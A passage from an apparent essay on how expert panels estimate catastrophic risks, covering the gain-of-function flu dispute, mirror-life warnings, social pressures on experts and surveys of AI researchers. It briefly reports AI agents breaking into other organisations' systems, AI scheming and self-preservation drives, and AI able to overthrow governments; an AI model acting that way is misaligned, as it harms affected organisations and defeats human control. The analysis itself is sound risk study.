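Lipsitch and Inglesby started with American reports of accidents in high-security laboratories, which recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models of how flu spreads put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. To estimate deaths, they used a world population of about 7 billion, infection rates of 24% to 38% from past flu pandemics, and an assumed fatality rate of 1% to 60% among those infected.

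One paper concluded that a year's work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Its lowest figure for deaths in a pandemic, 2 million, seems to be a mistake, because a 1% death rate among 24% of 7 billion people gives about 17 million. The correct figure leads to an expected toll of roughly 2,000, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.

Fouchier answered in January 2015 with a letter, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that the accident reports covered all kinds of laboratories and did not reflect the precautions in his own. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the starting infection rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He then lowered the chances of infection and onward spread to account for his laboratory's precautions and the nature of the virus.

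| Reason for lowering the risk | Fouchier's reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times | Many workers in the accident data had similar protection |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | As above, and somebody must notice the exposure |
| Treated and vaccinated people give off less virus | 100 times | Probably 5 to 8 times at best |
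| Quarantine | 100 times | No data, and somebody must notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | This contradicts the reasons given for the research |

Fouchier estimated that a laboratory with ten workers would have an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. He called this negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

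His probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. They put the yearly chance that a worker at a laboratory is infected at about 0.2%, and he put it at one in a million, which accounts for a factor of 2,000. The remaining factor of 20,000 comes from the last three rows of the table. Almost none of the gap comes from different observations, because both sides used the same accident reports and the same range of 5% to 60% for the spread of an ordinary pandemic virus.

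In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that an assessment should give some credit for better precautions, but they rejected Fouchier's use of the accident data. If no event occurs in n years, the true yearly rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, not 1/n. This rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15% per laboratory-year if all 2,044 laboratory-years involved viruses, and the limit is higher because many did not. A record of no infections is therefore compatible with a rate close to the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace.

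They also pointed to three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In each, staff had sent material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly believing that it was harmless or contained no dangerous virus. The best equipment in the sending laboratory could not protect workers in the receiving one, who had no reason to take special care.

The accidents show why multiplying the reductions together is a mistake. Suppose that treatment and quarantine would each cut the chance of spread by a factor of 100, but that neither can be used unless staff notice the exposure, and they miss one in ten. On average, the chance of spread would be (0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 1), or about 0.1, times what it would be without the precautions. This is about a tenfold reduction, not the 10,000-fold reduction that multiplying gives. Someone designing several safeguards for an AI system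 could make the same mistake if every safeguard relied on somebody noticing that the system was misbehaving.

The argument about ferrets also creates a problem for Fouchier, because researchers had justified the experiments as a way to learn which bird flu viruses might start a human pandemic. If the altered viruses tell us little about how a virus would spread among people, the danger is lower but so is the benefit. Fouchier anticipated this objection, arguing that the ferret results could still improve basic knowledge. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that he had earlier described the virus as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. They also quoted Michael Imperiale, a member of the biosecurity board, who said in 2012 that the first version of the paper had led members to believe that airborne infection killed the ferrets. A correction of the facts, as well as any pressure from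 officials, therefore probably contributed to the board's change of advice.

Fouchier's best general point is that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. How much more likely depends on the disputed probability of a laboratory-caused pandemic. With ten laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a 0.1% to 1% chance of one each year, compared with about 3% for a natural pandemic. At the top of that range, the research would increase the annual risk of a pandemic by about a third.

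Neither estimate is precise, but Fouchier's is much harder to believe. Lipsitch and Inglesby published a wide range, called it illustrative and listed reasons why it could be too high or too low. Fouchier's figure holds only if all his assumptions are roughly right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument fails, and that the risk would then be 0.01% a year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure. Ord and colleagues proposed this correction for very small probabilities.

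### Gryphon's comparison of risks

NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for a fuller assessment, according to CIDRAP News' *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study of the risks and benefits of altering influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The 1,001-page first version was published in December 2015 and the final report in April 2016.

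NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. The team could not provide it because nobody had collected the data, as *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explains. Human error was the main source of risk, but the team found only one set of error rates measured in biological workplaces, in a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. It took most of its other rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and apparently no count of its high-security laboratories.

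The team therefore compared experiments with one another. Suppose workers have accidents at an unknown rate r, and an accident leads to a pandemic with probability a for one virus and b for another. Then

risk of the first ÷ risk of the second = (r × a) ÷ (r × b) = a ÷ b

The unknown accident rate, r, cancels out of the ratio as long as it is about the same for both experiments. This is plausible, because people probably drop tubes equally often whatever is inside them. A government can use the ratio to decide which experiments need the strictest precautions, but not whether any of them is safe enough. An experiment ten times as dangerous as ordinary flu research might still be very safe, or ordinary flu research might already be too dangerous. Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledge that, without absolute numbers, the debate kept returning to how much risk was acceptable.

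The first version did include one tentative absolute figure, which the critic Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation examined in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). According to Klotz, the team knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu, over 20 years, but assumed that three had gone unreported. It also estimated that about 2% of infections would cause a local outbreak and that 20% of local outbreaks would cause a pandemic. On those assumptions, the laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

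Klotz thought that stating the risk in years could make people feel too safe. He used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the risk from the altered bird flu viruses and got a probability of about one in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. He assumed that a pandemic would kill about 90 million people, which makes the expected toll 16 deaths a year for each laboratory, and he doubted that any ethics board would approve a study with that expected toll. His probability is about 6,000 times Fouchier's and more than 500 times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. All three calculations start from accident records with very few infections, so most of the difference comes from the assumptions.

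Officials made a decision without settling the number. The biosecurity board recommended that the government restart funding once it had a system for reviewing the riskiest experiments, and the pause ended in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* had warned that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely important work would not be done or would move elsewhere.

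Ritterson and Casagrande's main recommendation was a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, which they compared to one that American aviation has used since the 1970s. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. The other airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Accident rates later fell to about a third of their early-1970s level, though better aircraft and training must account for some of that. Near misses are useful for judging rare disasters because they are far more common and often begin in the same way.

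### Estimating deliberate misuse

Accident rates don't help much in estimating the likelihood of a deliberate attack, which depends on what somebody wants to do and can do. In 2015, Crystal Boddie and colleagues used a Delphi study to ask specialists how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The specialists' answers ranged from almost impossible to almost certain, even after they had seen one another's views.

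In a 2025 report on AI in the life sciences, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, focused on what the technology could do. The committee judged that AI tools could help design fairly simple biological structures, such as individual molecules, but could not yet design an entirely new virus. It considered a shortage of suitable data a major obstacle, and recommended that the government watch for new data and capabilities that would change this assessment. Officials don't get a probability from this approach, but they learn which developments should make them worry more. Later experiments could also prove the committee's judgement about existing tools out of date.

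### The warning about mirror bacteria

The main molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, so there is no accident record. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and said that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe.

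Concern about mirror life dates back to at least 1992, when a letter to *Science* pointed out that it would be immune to attack by ordinary life and that scientists should think about this "before getting started" (Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*). The US National Science Foundation still awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The 2024 warning attracted more attention partly because of who gave it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the warning's authors had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it. People seldom argue that their own research should stop, so it is stronger evidence when they do. Suppose scientists in a field would issue such a warning 30% of the time if the danger were real and 3% if it were not. A reader who began with even odds should then be about 91% confident that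 the danger is real. If outside critics would issue the warning 60% and 30% of the time, their warning should leave the same reader only 67% confident. These numbers are invented, and a scientist can gain attention by changing sides, but the difference is worth taking into account.

Official bodies responded quickly. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that mirror life faced substantial technical barriers, and that the scientists behind the warning thought it impossible to create with current technology. The WHO has estimated that the ability to create it is probably at least a decade away, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life*. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* proposes acting before scientific progress or rivalry between countries makes prevention harder. The National Academies held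 a workshop in September 2025 and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records what speakers said and is not a consensus report. RAND's more recent *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still calls mirror life hypothetical and attributes the warning to "some scientists".

These documents are less independent than a reader might assume from their number. The National Academies state that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked for the workshop. Scientists who wrote the warning have organised further meetings through that fund. The Congressional Research Service based its judgement of feasibility on the original group's technical report. A government checking whether the group had made a mistake would learn more from immunologists and ecologists who had tried to prove it wrong.

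Even so, the scientists could recommend a clear course of action without estimating how likely a disaster was. They believed that nobody was trying to make mirror bacteria and that other research could supply most of the expected benefits, so giving up the goal would mean losing little. AI researchers who give a similar warning are asking companies and governments to give up a technology that already earns a great deal of money, so they will probably face many more demands for a probability estimate.

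### Secrecy and researchers' stake in their field

Panels on dangerous biology have a good reason to keep some information secret, since a full account of a risk can help someone cause the harm. But secrecy also prevents readers from checking a panel's judgement. In March 2012, the biosecurity board relied on unpublished H5N1 data and a classified security briefing. Osterholm called the briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, while Patterson said many members had found it thorough and helpful. She could not discuss its contents, so outsiders cannot tell which assessment was right.

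*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommends that the government publish its reviews of the riskiest experiments before the work begins. A review can give its reasons, its risk estimate and the assumptions behind it without explaining how to make a virus. Institutions also keep some information secret more to avoid embarrassment than to protect security. Ritterson and Casagrande found that many were reluctant to share accident reports because they feared how other organisations might use them. AI panels face a similar problem when they need a company's unpublished test results.

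Researchers' stake in their own field is harder to deal with because they often have information that nobody else has. Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and NIH had funded his work on flu transmission and that he held a related patent. He had an obvious interest in finding the risk negligible. He was also one of the few people who could describe his laboratory's precautions in detail, and an assessor who excluded him would have missed some of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no such laboratory to protect, but they were not neutral either, because they had publicly supported the funding pause and argued that the risks were exceptionally high.

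They proposed that people with no personal stake should direct the assessment, as in peer review. Fouchier would then have explained how his laboratory worked, and someone else would have decided whether to credit its precautions with a factor of ten or 100.

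## Whether reputation, funding and membership shape what panels say

Fouchier's stake in the bird flu debate was easy to identify. People who assess AI have more varied interests, which may push them in opposite directions. Some observers think experts play down the risk of catastrophe because warnings about it sound foolish, while others think experts exaggerate it because alarm now brings money and attention.

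### How silence can pass for agreement

If an expert warns of a catastrophe that she thinks has a 5% chance of happening, it probably won't happen, and she will look wrong to colleagues who remember the warning. If she says nothing and it does happen, few people will blame her in particular, because nearly everyone else said nothing too. An expert who cared only about her reputation would speak only if she stood to gain more than 19 times (0.95 ÷ 0.05) as much from being right as she would lose from being wrong.

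The economist Timur Kuran calls one form of this behaviour preference falsification. According to Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*, he means publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. An expert can misstate a probability in the same way, or leave it out.

The other panel members then have to interpret her silence. Suppose one of them thinks any given colleague has a 40% chance of being worried, and that a worried colleague would speak up half the time. When a colleague says nothing, this member should lower her estimate to 25%. But if worried colleagues never speak up, their silence is no evidence, and she should have stayed at 40%. Worried members who overestimate how often others would speak up will underestimate how many colleagues share their concern. The drafters write down what they heard, so the joint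 text records more agreement than exists.

Suppose that eight members of a hypothetical 20-member panel privately put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, but each will say so only if ten others do. None of them speaks, because even if seven did, the eighth would still need three more. The chairs could then sincerely report that the panel thought the risk remote, although 40% of its members did not.

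*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows why a small change in people's thresholds for acting can greatly change what a group does. Suppose the first of the eight worried members will speak regardless, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the eighth, who needs seven. All eight will end up speaking. But if the first member also needs one other person to speak first, all eight stay silent, though nobody's opinion of the risk has changed.

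The mechanism can also suppress reassuring views. In a group where doubters seem naive or in the pay of industry, the people who think the risk is negligible will keep quiet. The mechanism therefore differs from the least-drama hypothesis about climate scientists, which predicts error in only one direction.

### The price of speaking before 2015

In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, Stuart Russell described the professional risks of speaking about AI's dangers (*A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). He said that for years the idea that advanced machines might harm society had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. According to Russell, some researchers still did not take the idea entirely seriously, and experts who were deeply invested in AI's benefits sometimes saw talk of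 danger as an attack on their field by people who feared technology.

Russell also gave reasons unrelated to reputation for why researchers avoided the subject. Most were busy with nearer problems, and nobody had a rigorous framework for studying the long-term ones, so a researcher could avoid the subject for these reasons without hiding an opinion about it.

*Diary of a doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who joined the field during the deep learning boom, describes how colleagues at first mocked the author's worries about extinction. By about 2016 they listened politely and changed the subject, as if talking to a member of a cult. Machine-learning researchers in the author's circle had dismissed Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI. The AI professor David Krueger said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academics regarded people who worried about existential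 risk as "very fringe" until quite recently.

This testimony is good evidence that giving a warning could damage a researcher's reputation. It is weaker evidence that many researchers were hiding their fears. The witnesses were worried themselves, and the strangers in the memoir said they mostly thought about their own research, which sounds more like indifference than concealment. If most members of the 2009 AAAI panel were similarly indifferent, an anonymous vote would have produced much the same report.

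The two sides may also have been closer than their public arguments suggested. Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015) describes both sceptics and "believers" as opposing panic and wanting a few bright people to start preliminary work on the risks. A panel divided about the probability could have agreed on that recommendation without anyone hiding their views.

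### Comparing private and public answers

The best test would compare what experts write anonymously with what similar experts write under their own names. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI researchers and catastrophic risk. Etzioni's anonymous poll had no signed version to compare it with, and it asked about timing rather than catastrophic risk.

The closest evidence comes from other subjects. According to Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Luca Braghieri found that concern about social image led people to express political views they didn't hold in private. This made their public statements up to 50% less informative. Political opinions are often part of a person's identity, so the effect on a technical forecast could be smaller.

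People can also misjudge each other's views when nobody is lying. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* reports a survey of 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland. Each person rated their own worry about climate change and guessed how worried farmers and the public were. All groups underestimated the public's worry, and all except the farmers underestimated the farmers' worry.

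Surveys of AI researchers suggest a similar gap, though less directly. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* complains that machine-learning researchers' public discussions seem far too relaxed for a field in which half the people surveyed see at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the survey data might not support this conclusion, because a researcher may write 10% on a form without believing it firmly enough to act on it. In that case, the relaxed discussions would be the better guide to what researchers think.

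### Field's survey of why experts disagree

Honest experts may also disagree because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how familiar AI specialists were with ideas from safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers.

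The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that someone could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

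| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

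At least a fifth of respondents seem to have agreed with both the first statement and the last, since 43% and 77% add up to 120%. A person can consistently think that the public has heard too much about catastrophe and that engineers should still guard against it. A panel's drafters could truthfully describe a member with both views as either sceptical or concerned.

Many respondents did not know the basic ideas. Instrumental convergence is the theory that intelligent systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought AIs could always be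 turned off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is plausible, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, so the causation could run the other way. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The safety researchers, a group of ten people at most, knew the concepts and were much more worried than everyone else, which may explain part of the correlation.

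Field also gave each participant a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Less than five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing the subject, but the result doesn't support the theory that sceptics merely lack information.

A fellowship programme in AI safety funded the study, and the programme's participants made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. People already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The study's more useful finding for panels is that eminence in machine learning doesn't guarantee knowledge of the arguments about loss of control. A panel of distinguished researchers could be sincerely sceptical without having examined those arguments closely.

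### Two attempts to make speaking cheaper

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the conference and the letter among the events that brought AI safety closer to the mainstream that year. The signatories included Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich, who had all served on the 2009 AAAI panel, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and later one of the best-known sceptics.

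The letter did not mention extinction, so signing it carried little risk of embarrassment and gave almost no indication of how likely the signer thought a catastrophe was. Russell and Tegmark (2015) report in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that Robert Atkinson, who led the think tank ITIF, called even this modest campaign "Luddite-induced paranoia". They replied that his report contrasted with what experts had said on film at a panel he had chaired.

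The 22-word statement from 2023 was much bolder. Its signatories called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about some of the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge, so that people who shared a concern would know that others shared it too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement published the same day, also expresses the hope of widening the range of opinions people consider acceptable.

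The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and noted that no Meta leaders had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Field notes that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance of catastrophe below 1% that year.

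A list of signatories like this could change what the hypothetical panel reports without changing any member's estimate of the risk. If each of the eight worried members counts ten respected signatories outside the panel as the ten people she was waiting for, all eight will speak.

Horvitz signed in 2023, although he had co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel. AI had improved enormously in those 14 years, which is a good reason to become more worried, and he had listed loss of control as a topic for AI100 in 2014. The public record would look the same whether he had changed his mind or had been hiding his opinion, so it would be unfair to infer that he had been hiding it.

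The statement also did not record disagreement. Readers could count the signatories but not the researchers who had read it and declined to sign, so they could learn that concern was respectable but not how common it was. Once so many famous people have signed, declining may start to look odd.

### Scepticism as a political tool

In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined how people might use doubts about superintelligence for political purposes. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves another goal. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s encouraged the belief that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled. Companies selling fossil fuels and industrial chemicals later used similar methods to resist regulation.

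Baum argued that AI companies had the money and a possible motive to do the same. They would not have to invent the uncertainty, since nobody had built a superintelligent system and many experts sincerely doubted that anyone would. He also thought academics had a motive to play down dramatic claims about AI, including warnings of danger, if they remembered how earlier claims had hurt the field. Early AI researchers had failed to keep grand promises, and Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI after the critical Lighthill report of 1973.

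This second motive could have affected the 2009 panel, because many of its members were senior enough to remember a funding collapse. But Baum had no evidence about that panel, and he found only hints of politicised scepticism anywhere. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was constructive. In a survey of 45 projects to build general AI, only two were dismissive of the risks. Baum also didn't argue that the sceptics were wrong, since someone can repeat a true claim for a selfish reason.

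His tobacco comparison has so far fitted the leading AI companies poorly. Tobacco executives denied that their product was deadly, whereas three heads of AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Other critics therefore suspect the opposite motive.

### Whether companies, donors and the press now reward alarm

Transformer's article describes one way a company can profit by frightening people. The company's leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, present themselves as the responsible people to build it, and conclude that they must move quickly before someone worse does. The warning also promotes their product by suggesting how powerful it is.

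But the same article contains evidence of pressure not to raise alarm. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Researchers avoided some projects because they expected a refusal. According to another account from inside the company, claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks. These pressures are compatible, since a company can welcome talk of future superintelligence while discouraging evidence that the model it sells today misbehaves. Panels need that evidence more than they need talk of superintelligence, and they have more trouble getting it.

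Surveys so far don't show that working for a company generally makes researchers more alarmed about AI. In the University College London survey, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, and Responsible AI UK reports that the proportion was about the same in industry as in academia. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Few people in either sample are likely to have worked at the handful of companies building the most advanced models, so the surveys don't settle what those companies' employees think or what their executives gain.

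Donors have a clearer connection to the study of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The same circle of donors funds much of the training of new safety researchers, who often share offices, friends and houses in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer quotes a warning from a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, that concerned researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour. The paper compares this danger to the mistakes of people who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago.

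Donors can affect the evidence without paying anyone to lie, because they support people who already think the problem is serious, and those people become the specialists. Open Philanthropy helped fund AI Impacts, which runs Grace's surveys. Scientific American reports that Dietterich was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in the 2023 survey, and that he declined because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. Each sceptic who refuses for this reason makes the remaining sample more worried. Grace answered that AI Impacts' staff hold varied beliefs and that she had written a well-regarded article on the arguments against extinction risk from AI.

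The choice of members can matter more than any pressure on them afterwards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If a panel had 11 sceptics and nine concerned members, each holding their own group's median view, the panel's median would be 0.12%. Replacing two sceptics with two concerned members would raise it to 20%, without anyone changing their mind or saying anything insincere.

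Journalists and social media users can also reward strong claims. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and that a backlash was inevitable. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in distinguishing his warnings from theirs. An individual with a startling number probably gains more from this kind of attention than one of 40 people who sign a long report.

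### The insiders' warnings of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Other people had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important members of staff endorsed the warning and stayed.

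Several AI pioneers backed Coxon within about a day. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. By November he had joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That forecast is about what AI could do, and his probability of an actual catastrophe might be quite different.

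The marketing explanation fits these statements badly. A company that wants to sound powerful but trustworthy would not have its head of alignment science announce that it has no plan. Coxon gave up his job. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. That pause would be expensive for the company on whose board he sits.

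They have other interests, though. Hubinger and Christiano have spent much of their careers working on how to control advanced AI, and their work matters more if the danger is real. Transformer notes that Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. A researcher who resigns in public also gets attention he would not have had as an employee. None of this shows that they are insincere or that they lost nothing by speaking out.

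The endorsements came quickly, much as in Granovetter's model, where one person speaks and others follow. The endorsers may have been revealing worries they had long held, or joining an alarm that had become popular. According to UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the first explanation is doubtful at Anthropic because talk of such worries had been common there for years.

UW News asked five researchers at the University of Washington about the warnings and about incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor, was suspicious of the timing of the announcements and wondered whether OpenAI was trying to make its systems sound as frightening as Anthropic's, but he still found the agents' behaviour concerning. Franziska Roesner, a security researcher, blamed companies for running complicated, connected systems without standard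 safeguards, and thought people were sensationalising predictable failures as AI risk. Noah Smith, a computer scientist, wanted to know what tools, permissions and safeguards the agents had been given before drawing wider conclusions.

Chirag Shah partly agreed with critics such as Timnit Gebru, who argue that AI companies spread fear to distract people from the harm they already cause. He also agreed with Hinton that the security threats were real, and saw no contradiction between the two views. In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that if companies say their technology threatens human existence, the public that funds it should insist on more than promises of economic growth.

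Smith's reply is the most useful to a panel, because more information about the experiments would answer it. Calo may be right to suspect the timing of the announcement, but the announcement could still be true. Academics have interests too. A security researcher who classes the incidents as security failures is applying her expertise and also making a case for her own field.

### Telling bias from honest judgement

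Each side of the debate can easily accuse the other of bad motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, includes six speakers who thought researchers and institutions were avoiding an unsettling subject through denial, self-censorship or motivated reasoning. Another speaker attributed the fear of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. Such explanations are hard to refute, and people on either side could have these motives and still reach correct conclusions.

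A better test would be an experiment that asks a large group of experts for the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe, with half assigned at random to answer under their own names and the rest anonymously. If the named experts gave lower figures, that would be evidence that reputation discourages alarm. Higher figures would suggest that it encourages alarm, and similar figures would suggest that most experts say what they think. The experts could also guess one another's answers, as the Irish farmers did, which would show whether they misjudge what their silent colleagues think.

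Suppose 40% of experts would anonymously give a probability of at least 5%, but only 30% would do so under their own names. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 350 experts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No panel is that large, though Grace's surveys are. Even then, the result might not apply to a panel, whose members know one another and have to argue face to face.

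Funding is harder to assign at random, so researchers would have to follow people whose jobs or grants change. If scientists regularly became more worried after leaving an AI company, and nothing else explained it, the company had probably been restraining them. If they became less worried after a safety grant ended, the donors had probably influenced them. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because people also change jobs when their opinions change.

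Private records would be better evidence of motive. Tobacco companies' internal documents showed that their scientists had accepted dangers the companies publicly disputed. An AI company's internal documents could show whether its staff thought the risk was larger or smaller than its executives told governments and expert panels.

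## How the panels' statements have held up

Anyone can compare what the panels published with what happened next. The committee behind AI100 invited this comparison in 2016, when it hoped its first report would prove useful "for both its failures and successes" as a prediction. The second panel, Littman and colleagues, responded by ending its 2021 report with notes on the first.

The table scores 16 statements against events up to December 2026. Some are forecasts, and others describe AI when they were written. One comes from *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, part of AI100's 2021 report.

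| Date and source | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009, Horvitz and Selman | AI has shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" | A fair account of the years before 2009, but not of recent ones | Right when written |
| August 2009, Horvitz and Selman | Criminals and hostile governments might use AI in computer attacks | Criminals and state-linked groups do | Right |
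| August 2009, Horvitz and Selman | Radical outcomes have a "low likelihood" | No catastrophe, but the claim has no number or deadline | Too vague |
| September 2016, AI100 | Cites a forecast that self-driving cars will be in wide use by 2020 | Driverless taxis run in some cities, but most cars still have drivers | Wrong |
| September 2016, AI100 | More real-time translation between people is on the "near horizon" | Phones could do this by 2021 | Right |
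| September 2016, AI100 | Research on robot arms will be useful in the home "perhaps around 2025" | Depends on what counts as useful | Too vague |
| September 2016, AI100 | Machines with self-sustaining long-term goals are unlikely "in the near future" | Depends on what counts as such a goal, and as near | Too vague |
| September 2016, AI100 | A typical North American city in 2030 is likely to have flying vehicles and personal robots | Just over three years remain | Still open |
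| September 2016, AI100 | Older forms of AI will revive within 15 years as deep learning reaches its limits | Larger deep-learning models have produced the main advances so far | Still open |
| October 2016, White House covering letter | General AI is "very unlikely" within 20 years | Almost ten years remain | Still open |
| September 2021, Littman and colleagues | AI will probably stay very far from human abilities unless it has closer ties to the physical world | AI reached gold-medal level in mathematics in 2025 without them | Wrong for mathematics |
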